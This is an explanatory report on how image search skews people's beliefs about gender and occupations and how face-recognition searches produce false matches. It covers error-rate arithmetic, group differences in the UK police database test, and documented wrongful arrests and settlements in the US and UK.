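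Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found much larger effects for jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They showed 130 people pictures of workers in each job, either 90% or 50% of them men. After the balanced pictures, 58% of answers named a woman as more likely to have the job, compared with 31% after the skewed ones. Participants choosing between a male and a female applicant also picked the woman almost 25 percentage points more often after the balanced pictures.

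Most of the change in people's answers in that experiment came from the balanced pictures. People had leaned towards men before they saw any pictures, and the pages with 90% men barely changed their answers. But in a further experiment with 137 people, a page of mostly men shifted answers towards men, and a page with 70% women caused a larger shift towards women. A third experiment, with 128 people, repeated the effect on hiring choices.

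Much of the gap between these results and Kay and colleagues' 7 points is probably due to how familiar the jobs were. People already had fairly accurate ideas about the ordinary jobs in the earlier study, and a few pictures did little to change them. Someone who has never heard of a lapidary has almost nothing but the pictures to go on. The hiring result is therefore a poor guide to how employers would choose nurses or engineers, but it may apply to new occupations or to children first learning about work.

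Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) measured both the skew and its effect on a larger scale in *Online images amplify gender bias*. For 685 occupations, Google's pictures were on average about 57% male, compared with 54% in US census figures. In the experiment, which 423 people completed, participants searched Google for 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture or a written description of each, while a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with the occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

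The pictures people uploaded were more gendered than the texts by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ratings of people who uploaded pictures were only 0.06 more gendered than those of either other group. The difference in ratings was much larger for some occupations. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 after texts and −0.62 after pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the effect to priming, in which a recent picture influences the next answer, so it could fade quickly.

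Guilbeault and colleagues followed the participants for three days, but only with an implicit association test, which infers bias from how quickly people pair words such as "women" and "science". Only the picture group still scored higher than the control group. Psychologists dispute how reliable this test is, and the researchers call their results from it suggestive. They did not report repeating the direct ratings later, so the follow-up doesn't show how long the 0.06 lasted. The experiment repeated an earlier one by the same team and added a control group.

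Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million images and videos and found that women appear younger than men, especially in high-status occupations. Rohrbach and colleagues (2026) audited Google image searches about politics in several countries. They described the evidence that women are under-represented as mixed, although women consistently made up well under half of the people shown. How skewed such results are depends on the standard, since a page with 30% women falls short of equality but matches a parliament with 30% women.

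### Effects that are hard to measure

When one user sees one wrong label, researchers have almost nothing to study. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiments judged errors on pictures of strangers, but William Damien found his late grandmother's portrait in a search for "dog". To measure the effect of an error like that, an experimenter would have to subject someone to one. User complaints show that such errors can hurt, but they come only from people who noticed an error and chose to complain, so they can't be used to estimate the average harm.

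Publicity carried Alciné's screenshot to people around the world, and if the harm is to the standing of Black people as a group, each new reader could add to it. But those readers also learned that the label was offensive and that Google had apologised, which may have weakened the association for some of them. The publicity also led Google to remove the label. To estimate the net effect, a researcher would need to compare people who had read the story with similar people who had not, and find a way to separate the story's effect from that of everything else they had read about race.

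The effect of a slight skew repeated over very many searches is hard to determine because it depends on how long each change in a person's estimate lasts. Suppose each page of results moves the estimate 7% of the remaining way towards the proportion it shows, and the change never fades. Ten searches would then move the estimate about halfway. But if the pages show 45% women for a job that is half women, no number of searches could push the estimate below 45%. If each change fades within an hour, the effect would not build up. We cannot tell from the experiments which of these happens, and nearly everyone already uses search engines, so there is no obvious unexposed group to compare with.

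Even a tiny lasting effect could matter. If skewed pictures led employers to choose a man instead of a woman in one hiring decision in 1,000, then 1,000 women would miss out on a job in every million decisions. None of them could find out that a search page had played a part. An experiment would need about 4 million people in each group to detect a change that small in a choice that otherwise splits evenly.

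## How does a face search return the wrong person?

A face search chooses among people rather than the labels a photo app uses, such as "dog" and "person". The police compare a photograph of someone they want to identify, called the probe image, with a gallery of known faces. UK forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds roughly 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its software.

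### From a photograph to a list of names

Patrick Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face-recognition software from around the world. His *Face Recognition* (2026) describes the steps of a search. The software first detects the face in the probe image and aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in roughly standard positions. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar templates for different people.

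The software compares the probe's template with the template of every face in the gallery. A common method is to multiply the corresponding numbers in the two templates and add up the results. Suppose each template had only three numbers, and the probe's were 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A gallery face with 0.8, 0.6 and 0 would get a similarity score of 0.96, and one with 0, 0.6 and 0.8 would get 0.48. Real templates usually have hundreds of numbers, which rarely correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose. A high score between two strangers is therefore as hard to explain as a wrong photo label.

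The software then ranks the gallery faces by score, and the system's owner decides how many of them an investigator sees. The owner can choose a fixed number of candidates. In Grother's example, the investigator sees eight, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. The owner can instead set a threshold. With a threshold of 3.0, the investigator would see only the top face in that example, and if no face reached 3.0, the list would be empty.

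Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face in front of the camera and the owner's stored template. Grother cites Apple's claim that its Face ID system wrongly matches a stranger about once in 1,000,000 comparisons. Apple warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. A stranger must also have the phone in hand to exploit such an error. In a search, any face in the gallery could match, and the people in the gallery usually don't know about the search.

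### When the culprit is not in the gallery

A system that returns eight candidates does so even when the culprit is not in the gallery. Some face always scores highest, just as a classifier with no label for goats still scores some other label highest. Grother therefore puts the software's false alarm rate in such searches at 100%. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's report on the software behind the UK police database, also notes that without a threshold, every candidate is a false match if the person is not in the gallery.

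The first face on the list is only the highest-scoring one in the gallery, and some face will rank first even if the culprit is not in the gallery. When the culprit does appear on a list of eight, the other seven faces belong to other people, unless the gallery holds several pictures of the culprit. Agencies that use such lists rely on a person to reject the wrong faces.

### How small error rates add up

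A threshold allows an empty result, but a search of a large gallery can still produce false matches. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. Grother gives this formula for the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one false match:

chance = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(gallery size)

The part in brackets is the chance that a single comparison is correct, and every comparison has to be correct. Apple claims a false match rate of 1 in a million for Face ID. If software with that error rate searched a gallery of a million faces, the expected number of false matches would be 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance that every comparison is correct is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 37%, so such a search would return at least one innocent person about 63% of the time.

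Even a small gallery produces false matches if the system runs enough searches. Grother imagines a casino that compares its 10,000 daily visitors with a list of 500 known cheats, using the same false match rate. Each innocent visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so the casino gets about five false alarms a day.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches on the gallery of a million, and the system returns only the highest-scoring face above the threshold. The culprit is in the gallery in half of the searches, and the system finds 90% of those culprits, giving 450 right names. In the other 500 searches, 63% return a false match, giving 316 wrong names. About 59% of the returned names are then right. The true share would be a little lower, because this estimate ignores false names returned when the culprit is in the gallery.

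Now suppose the false match rate is ten times higher for one group, and everyone in the probe images and the gallery belongs to that group. The table shows the calculation for both rates and adds a smaller gallery.

| Gallery | False match rate | Chance of a false match if the culprit is absent | Right names | Wrong names | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 450 | 316 | 59% |
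| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 450 | 48 | 90% |

In the small gallery, the number of wrong names rises almost tenfold. In the large gallery it can only rise to 500, because the system returns one name per search. If it returned every face above the threshold, a search for a culprit who is not in the gallery would return about ten innocent people instead of one.

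Real galleries include people from different demographic groups, and most false matches are between people of the same group. Grother gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger, with no false matches between the two. If police search for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery, they get about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the gallery but accounts for 96% of the false matches.

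The formula assumes that the software makes every comparison separately and that all pairs of strangers are equally likely to match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of the agency's results on group differences, notes that some search algorithms do not make separate comparisons. Grother adds that with some algorithms the chance of a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. An owner can also raise the threshold for a larger gallery, but the system will then miss more culprits.

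### What a "93% match" means

A similarity score has no fixed meaning outside the software that produced it, so a "93% match" in a police file does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Grother shows the scores that several algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One from Idemia gave 6803.72 and one from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than 1 in 2 million comparisons of different people would score as high. An older NEC algorithm gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was a failed match, because about 1 in 500 comparisons of different people would reach it. A company could rescale any of these scores to run from 0 to 100 and add a percent sign, but the result would still not be a probability.

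The chance that a match is right also depends on facts outside the pictures, such as how often the culprit is in the gallery. In the example with a gallery of a million, the culprit was there in half the searches, and 59% of the names returned were right. If the culprit is there in only one search in ten, 1,000 searches return 90 right names and 569 wrong ones, so only 14% are right, even with the same software and threshold.

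To judge a score, an investigator needs to know how often the same software, searching a gallery of similar size, gives a score that high when the person is not in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured this for the police database's software with a gallery of about 180,000 pictures. Of 3,914 searches for people not in the gallery, 13.1% returned somebody with a score of 0.75 or more, and none returned anybody with a score of 0.9 or more. In this test, a score of 0.93 would have been strong evidence of a match and a score of 0.75 would have been weak evidence. Even a very high score does not rule out an identical twin, because comparisons between the one pair of twins in the test gave scores typical of two pictures of the same person.

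### Differences between groups

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender and found higher error rates for darker-skinned women (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). People often cite *Gender Shades* as evidence that face searches misidentify Black women, but it did not measure false matches, because such software never compares one person's face with another's. The study did give good reason to suspect that other face software had similar faults.

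In a large study published in December 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently for different groups, and that false matches varied much more between groups than misses did. According to Grother's summary, false match rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms.

However, the study also found that some highly accurate search algorithms had differences in false matches too small to detect, according to a summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019). *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, used this finding to answer claims of bias. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* counted six suppliers of such algorithms and argued that bias could not be inherent in the technology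 if some products avoid it. That is a fair argument against the claim that all face recognition must be biased, but it does not help someone whose local police use a different product. NIST advised owners to know their own algorithm.

Some recent software still has very different false match rates for different groups of people. For a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, Grother reports a rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These rates come from one-to-one comparisons at a single threshold, and Grother picked out extreme groups. NIST also makes the comparison deliberately hard by pairing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. But a gallery contains many such pairs, and at a rate of 1 in 72, searching even 100 similar faces would probably produce a false match.

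Suppliers say their software is improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its software ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest search tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and was in the "top tier" for fairness in false matches. This is the company's own account, and a high rank does not show how much false match rates still differ between groups.

### The test of the UK police database

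The National Physical Laboratory's report is the clearest published account of face search software that a police force was using at the time. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. They then searched for the volunteers in a gallery of custody pictures with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. With no match-score threshold, the software ranked the volunteer's reference picture first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the gallery contained it.

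The researchers then took the volunteer's own picture out of the gallery and counted how often the software returned somebody else. The table gives the share of these searches that produced at least one false match at each of four thresholds.

| Person in the probe image | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
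| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate for Black women was about 25 times that for Black men, a gap that the combined rate for Black people (5.5%) does not show. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, still far above the 0.4% for Black men.

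Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test. But the software then found only 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery, compared with 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8. At 0.9, it found only 83.0% of the Black men. The Home Office says that at the setting police used, the software found a person who was in the gallery in over 99% of searches. The laboratory's figures suggest that this setting was about 0.8 or lower. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

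The test may understate how often false matches occur in practice. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery. If false matches rose in proportion, the share of searches returning one at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to roughly 20%, though this software may not scale that way. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly sharp and well posed, while police often search with stills from security cameras.

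The laboratory also estimated who would appear as false matches if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. In its arrest figures, Black women made up about 1% of those arrested, but they would be 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men made up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the false top candidates, the largest share of any group. The laboratory concluded that whom police search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the software does. Its estimate assumes a gallery with equal numbers from each group. Black women probably make up a much smaller share of the real database, so there would be fewer of them for a search to return by mistake.

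Cognitec, which makes the software, replied that the tested version was old. It had released version 5.5 in 2020 and was selling version 5.9 by the time of the test, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A spokeswoman said that several upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. NIST's results partly support this. Cognitec's false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with a 2024 one. But the 2024 algorithm belongs to a different product series, so this is indirect evidence about version 5.9. In its reply, Cognitec did not dispute the results for version 5.5, which the police were still using.

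The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant variation between groups, and that operational testing would begin early in 2026. This assurance is weaker than it sounds because the laboratory also found no statistically significant group difference in false matches for the old software at a threshold of 0.85. A useful comparison would measure how many culprits each algorithm finds at such a setting.

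### Where the differences may come from

NIST attributes misses largely to bad photographs. A camera may under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an awkward angle. Ageing also causes misses, especially for people first photographed as children. In one of Grother's examples, the gallery pictures showed people in their early teens, and ten years later an algorithm from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. A miss can lead to a wrong name if the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, because everyone on a list without the culprit is innocent.

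NIST finds false matches even in excellent photographs and attributes them mainly to the similarity of the faces themselves. Very bad photographs can add more. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a different person, and that the false match rate rises when the head is turned to the side. A blurred still from a security camera may therefore make the software miss the right person and match a wrong one.

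Unbalanced training data is the most common explanation for why false match rates vary between groups, and the best-known explanation for the gorilla label. Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces. Every algorithm is tested on the same faces, which suggests that the faces are not the whole cause. But NIST tests each algorithm without looking inside it or inspecting its training pictures, so it cannot show that a better mix of pictures led to the lower rates.

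The evidence on age seems contradictory. NIST finds more false matches among older people, but in the UK test, at a threshold of 0.8, the rate was only 0.1% for people aged 42 and over, compared with 5.2% for people in their twenties. (Biometric Update's article nevertheless lists older people among those with higher error rates.) The make-up of the gallery may explain much of the difference. About three-quarters of the pictures in the UK gallery showed people aged 40 or under, so older volunteers had fewer people of a similar age to be mistaken for. NIST's one-to-one tests compare people within the same age group, which removes that advantage.

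### General-purpose models as face matchers

Some AI models that answer questions about pictures can also compare faces, although their developers did not build them for this. Öztürk and colleagues tested nine publicly available models of this kind, including one specially trained on faces. They showed each model pairs of faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each pair was to show the same person. They excluded one model from the analysis because it only ever gave two different scores.

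Each remaining model's error rate was measured at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. On a test with many pictures of each person, the rate was 5.1% for the model trained on faces, 8.5% for the best general model and over 30% for the two worst. With fewer pictures per person, even the face-trained model's rate was 29%. At a false match rate of 5.1%, searching a gallery of a million faces would produce about 51,000 false matches. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but only four of the models gave scores fine enough to reach a rate of 1 in 1,000.

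Contrary to the usual pattern, five of the eight models had their highest error rate on white people in the first test. Öztürk and colleagues warn that a model can look fair simply because it is bad at recognising everyone. The tested models were small, with 2 to 8 billion adjustable numbers, so the results are a poor guide to how the largest commercial models would perform.

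## How does a false face match lead to an arrest or removal from a shop?

A face search returns a list of faces or a single name, and people decide what happens next. In a typical US investigation, an officer picks a candidate, a witness or another officer compares the pictures, and a magistrate decides whether to issue an arrest warrant. Any of them could catch a false match.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

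On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security camera filmed him in poor light. A baseball cap hid part of his face, and he never looked straight at the camera. Police apparently did not try to identify him for about five months, according to a complaint that Michigan Public (2020) quoted.

In March 2019 the Michigan State Police compared a still from the video with driving-licence photographs for Detroit police, according to the ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*. The search returned Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. According to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, the state police headed their report with a warning in bold capitals that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause, which is the level of evidence US police need for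 an arrest.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, later helped Williams sue the city. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and had a colleague show it to a security consultant for the shop. She had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the video. Police had already told her that their lead came from a face search, and she looked at a still from the video while she chose. She was therefore repeating the software's comparison with the same footage, so her choice gave the police no new evidence.

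The detective's warrant request mentioned the face-recognition "hit". It left out that the consultant had never seen the thief, and that the software had matched an expired licence photograph of Williams but not his current one. Police also had a number plate from other thefts they thought the same man had committed, and it had no connection with Williams.

Officers arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. At the time of the theft, he was driving home from work outside Detroit. Prosecutors dropped the case. The complaint is one side's account and was never tested at trial, but the police chief at the time called the detective's work "sloppy", and Detroit's city attorney acknowledged police misconduct, as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

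### Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma and Maryland

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone withdrew thousands of dollars from Maryland bank branches by impersonating account holders. An investigator at SunTrust, one of the banks, sent a security-camera picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, a white woman living in Oklahoma, according to Yu and Wessler, two of her lawyers at the ACLU.

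The bank investigator told Montgomery County police in a memo that face-recognition software had "suggested" Williams. The ACLU's (2026) letter to the county's police chief lists details missing from the memo, including who ran the search, which picture they used, how many other candidates the software returned and who compared the photographs afterwards. Nobody has publicly identified the software or the gallery of photographs it searched. Without these facts, it is impossible to estimate how likely the match was to be right.

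Ten days later, the investigator sent a memo to police in Prince George's and Anne Arundel counties. According to the ACLU's (2026) letter to Prince George's County, this memo did not mention a face search. It said that the impostor "was recognized as" Williams, a suspect in an earlier case, which made an unverified match look like a record of previous offences.

One Montgomery County detective wrote in an email, copied to a Prince George's sergeant, that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and wanted "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that either force followed this up. Another Montgomery County detective compared the bank's pictures with old arrest photographs of Williams and decided that they showed the same woman. In his application for charges, he wrote that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect". He noted her 2017 arrest in Oklahoma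 for writing bad cheques but did not mention the face search. According to the Prince George's application, she "was recognized from earlier ID Thefts the bank suffered".

On 23 June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Lawton, Oklahoma. Guards ran a routine identity check, found a Maryland warrant and detained her. She spent 23 days in jail in Oklahoma, three months in Montgomery County and more than two months in Prince George's County, although she had never been to Maryland before. Prosecutors dropped the last charges in December 2021. Public Facebook posts had placed her in Oklahoma at the relevant time, and police seem never to have investigated the payee named on one fraudulent cheque.

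The deadline for a malicious-prosecution claim had passed by the time the ACLU wrote to the police in 2026. The Banner reported that Montgomery County police declined to comment and that Prince George's County police did not respond. Anne Arundel County police said they corroborate outside tips before applying for charges.

The table shows who knew about the face search in each case.

| Person | Robert Williams | Kimberlee Williams |
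|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Michigan State Police | An unknown member of an email list |
| Investigating police | Knew | Montgomery County knew; the bank told the other two counties only that she "was recognized" |
| Who confirmed the match | The shop's consultant, who knew | Detectives, of whom at least Montgomery County's knew |
| Magistrate | Knew of the "hit" but not its weaknesses | Did not know, from the applications in Montgomery and Prince George's counties |
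| Person arrested | Got no explanation at the arrest | Learned of it later |

### Lipps, Dillon and Choudhury

In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reported that detectives had run a facial recognition search on surveillance footage. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reported that the police later gave a different account. They said that police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched with the photograph on a fake ID the suspect had used, and that Fargo detectives had wrongly assumed someone had searched with the bank footage too.

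The photograph on a fake ID may not show the person who carries it, so even a correct match to that photograph would not have shown that Lipps was in the bank. She was in custody for nearly six months, though part of her time in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations. The charges were dismissed because bank records showed she had been in Tennessee.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child in November 2023. A facial recognition search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office returned Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a "93 percent match", which does not mean the match had a 93% chance of being right. Two witnesses then picked him out of a photo line-up, and police arrested him in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Prosecutors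 filed no charges.

Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, England, spent about 10 hours in police custody in January 2026 over a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the officers who came to interview him laughed at how little he resembled the suspect. He found out about the police's face search only after he complained. Thames Valley Police wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, but said it was not racial profiling because officers had compared the pictures themselves. His lawyer, Gould, says in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Choudhury was in the database police searched only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

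### Why later checks miss the error

A photo line-up works best when police have found the suspect through something other than appearance, such as a fingerprint or a number plate. If they have the wrong person, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up. A face search removes this protection because it searches thousands or millions of people for somebody who resembles the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect, so that person may well look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up.

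Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time (all invented figures). If the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, a pick raises that chance to 86% when an innocent suspect would look ordinary (0.6 ÷ 0.7), but only to 60% when an innocent suspect would be a lookalike (0.6 ÷ 1.0). If a second witness independently picks the same person, the chances rise to 97% and 69%. So the two witnesses in Dillon's case were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

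An officer who compares the photographs and decides that the two faces look alike may have confirmed only that the software found a similar face, since the software has already selected for resemblance. Officers relied on their own comparisons in the cases of Kimberlee Williams, Lipps and Choudhury.

Experiments suggest that people are bad at checking a system's suggested matches, even with decent photographs. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave participants candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The examiners' advantage may come from training and selection,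 since practice alone seems to help little.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a decision, supposedly from a computer or another person, that the pair did or did not match. Seeing the decision shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale. They still told matching and non-matching pairs apart as well as before, but they were more inclined to give the answer they had seen.

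Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. In this experiment, however, a decision had the same influence whether it came from a computer or a person. A detective who hears that a bank "recognized" somebody may therefore be as biased as one who hears that software made the match.

In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. People matched faces better with its help than without it, but not as well as the system did alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers. The experiments' error rates do not apply directly to police investigations, where pictures are often worse and an officer may know about a suspect's past arrests. But the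 results give little reason to expect that an officer's quick look will catch most false matches.

Evidence unrelated to the face, such as a time card or a bank record, is a much better check because it does not become misleading when two people look alike. Police often overlooked such evidence, and sometimes visible differences too. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, New Jersey police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to somebody else.

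### What magistrates and defendants learn about the search

A magistrate cannot question a face search that the warrant application leaves out. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered such an application in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. He also saw "good reason" to think that the warrant would not have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This was an early ruling, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

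Once prosecutors bring charges, the defence needs details of the face search to challenge it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case, New York police ran a face search and witnesses then picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs. His lawyers asked for the software's name and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the other candidates and their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide this kind of information because the defence could use it to question both the identification and the investigation.

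The full candidate list can be especially useful because, if the defendant came sixth or five other candidates had similar scores, the defence can ask why police investigated only one of them. But *Arteaga* is a state ruling that does not bind courts outside New Jersey, and it helps only defendants who know that police ran a search. The application in Kimberlee Williams's case said that she "was recognized", so her lawyers could not have known from it that there was a candidate list to request.

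There may be no record to disclose. According to a summary by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate in the UK found that forces were not recording how they used face searches and that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to new rules without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) sets out the terms, which the court can enforce for four years.

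Detroit police may now run face searches only for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so a theft like the one at Shinola would no longer qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Police cannot seek a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up, and they need independent evidence against a suspect before holding a line-up. The officer running the line-up must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.

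The disclosure rules address several omissions in Williams's case. The report on a search must show the original probe image and any edits, list the features that make it less reliable, and give the date of the matched photograph. It must also include the number of other pictures of the same person in the database. This would have alerted a magistrate to the difference between Williams's expired and current licences. Police have to attach the report to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if they bring charges.

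The settlement also required Detroit to audit face searches that had led to arrests or warrants between February 2017 and August 2023. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a line-up, police had to notify the prosecutor. The ACLU (2024) noted that prosecutors might then pass this information to defence lawyers, but the settlement did not require police to tell the people they arrested.

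Facial recognition searches by Detroit police have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*. That page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so the figure may be unreliable. The settlement also cannot explain the whole drop, because the police chief had announced stricter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's arrest. Yu and Wessler's list includes no Detroit arrest after hers, which is encouraging, but wrongful arrests can take years to become public.

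Maryland's 2024 law is less specific than Detroit's rules. Under it, a face match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, but the law does not specify what kind of further evidence police need. An officer could argue that his own comparison of two photographs is enough. An Indiana law, like Detroit's rules, requires other evidence before a line-up.

### False matches in shops

A shop can act on a false match within minutes, without approval from a court or prosecutor. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to alert staff when someone entering appeared to be a suspected shoplifter. Acting on false matches, staff confronted people, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. False matches were more common in shops serving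 mostly Black and Asian communities, and Rite Aid had installed the system disproportionately in non-white areas.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Rite Aid in December 2023. According to its complaint, one picture in the gallery set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. One person could not have visited all those shops in that time, and a simple check for impossible journeys would have exposed the fault. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of using poor photographs and training its staff badly. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition in its shops.

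More recently, the live face-recognition system used by the British discount chain B&M led one of its shops in Essex to accuse Rennea Nelson, a midwife who was six months pregnant, of shoplifting, according to Big Brother Watch's *AI facial recognition wrongly flags a software engineer and midwife as criminals*. A private system can also contribute to an arrest. The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests includes that of Jason Killinger, whom a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested after a casino's face-recognition system misidentified him.

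### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition as of March 2026. In April, Yu and Wessler counted fourteen. All fourteen arrests had happened by August 2025, so the counts differ because of which cases each organisation knew about or chose to include. The lower figure matches a Washington Post count of at least eight in January 2025 plus Lipps, whose case became widely known in 2026. The ACLU represents people in such cases and hears of some before the press does.

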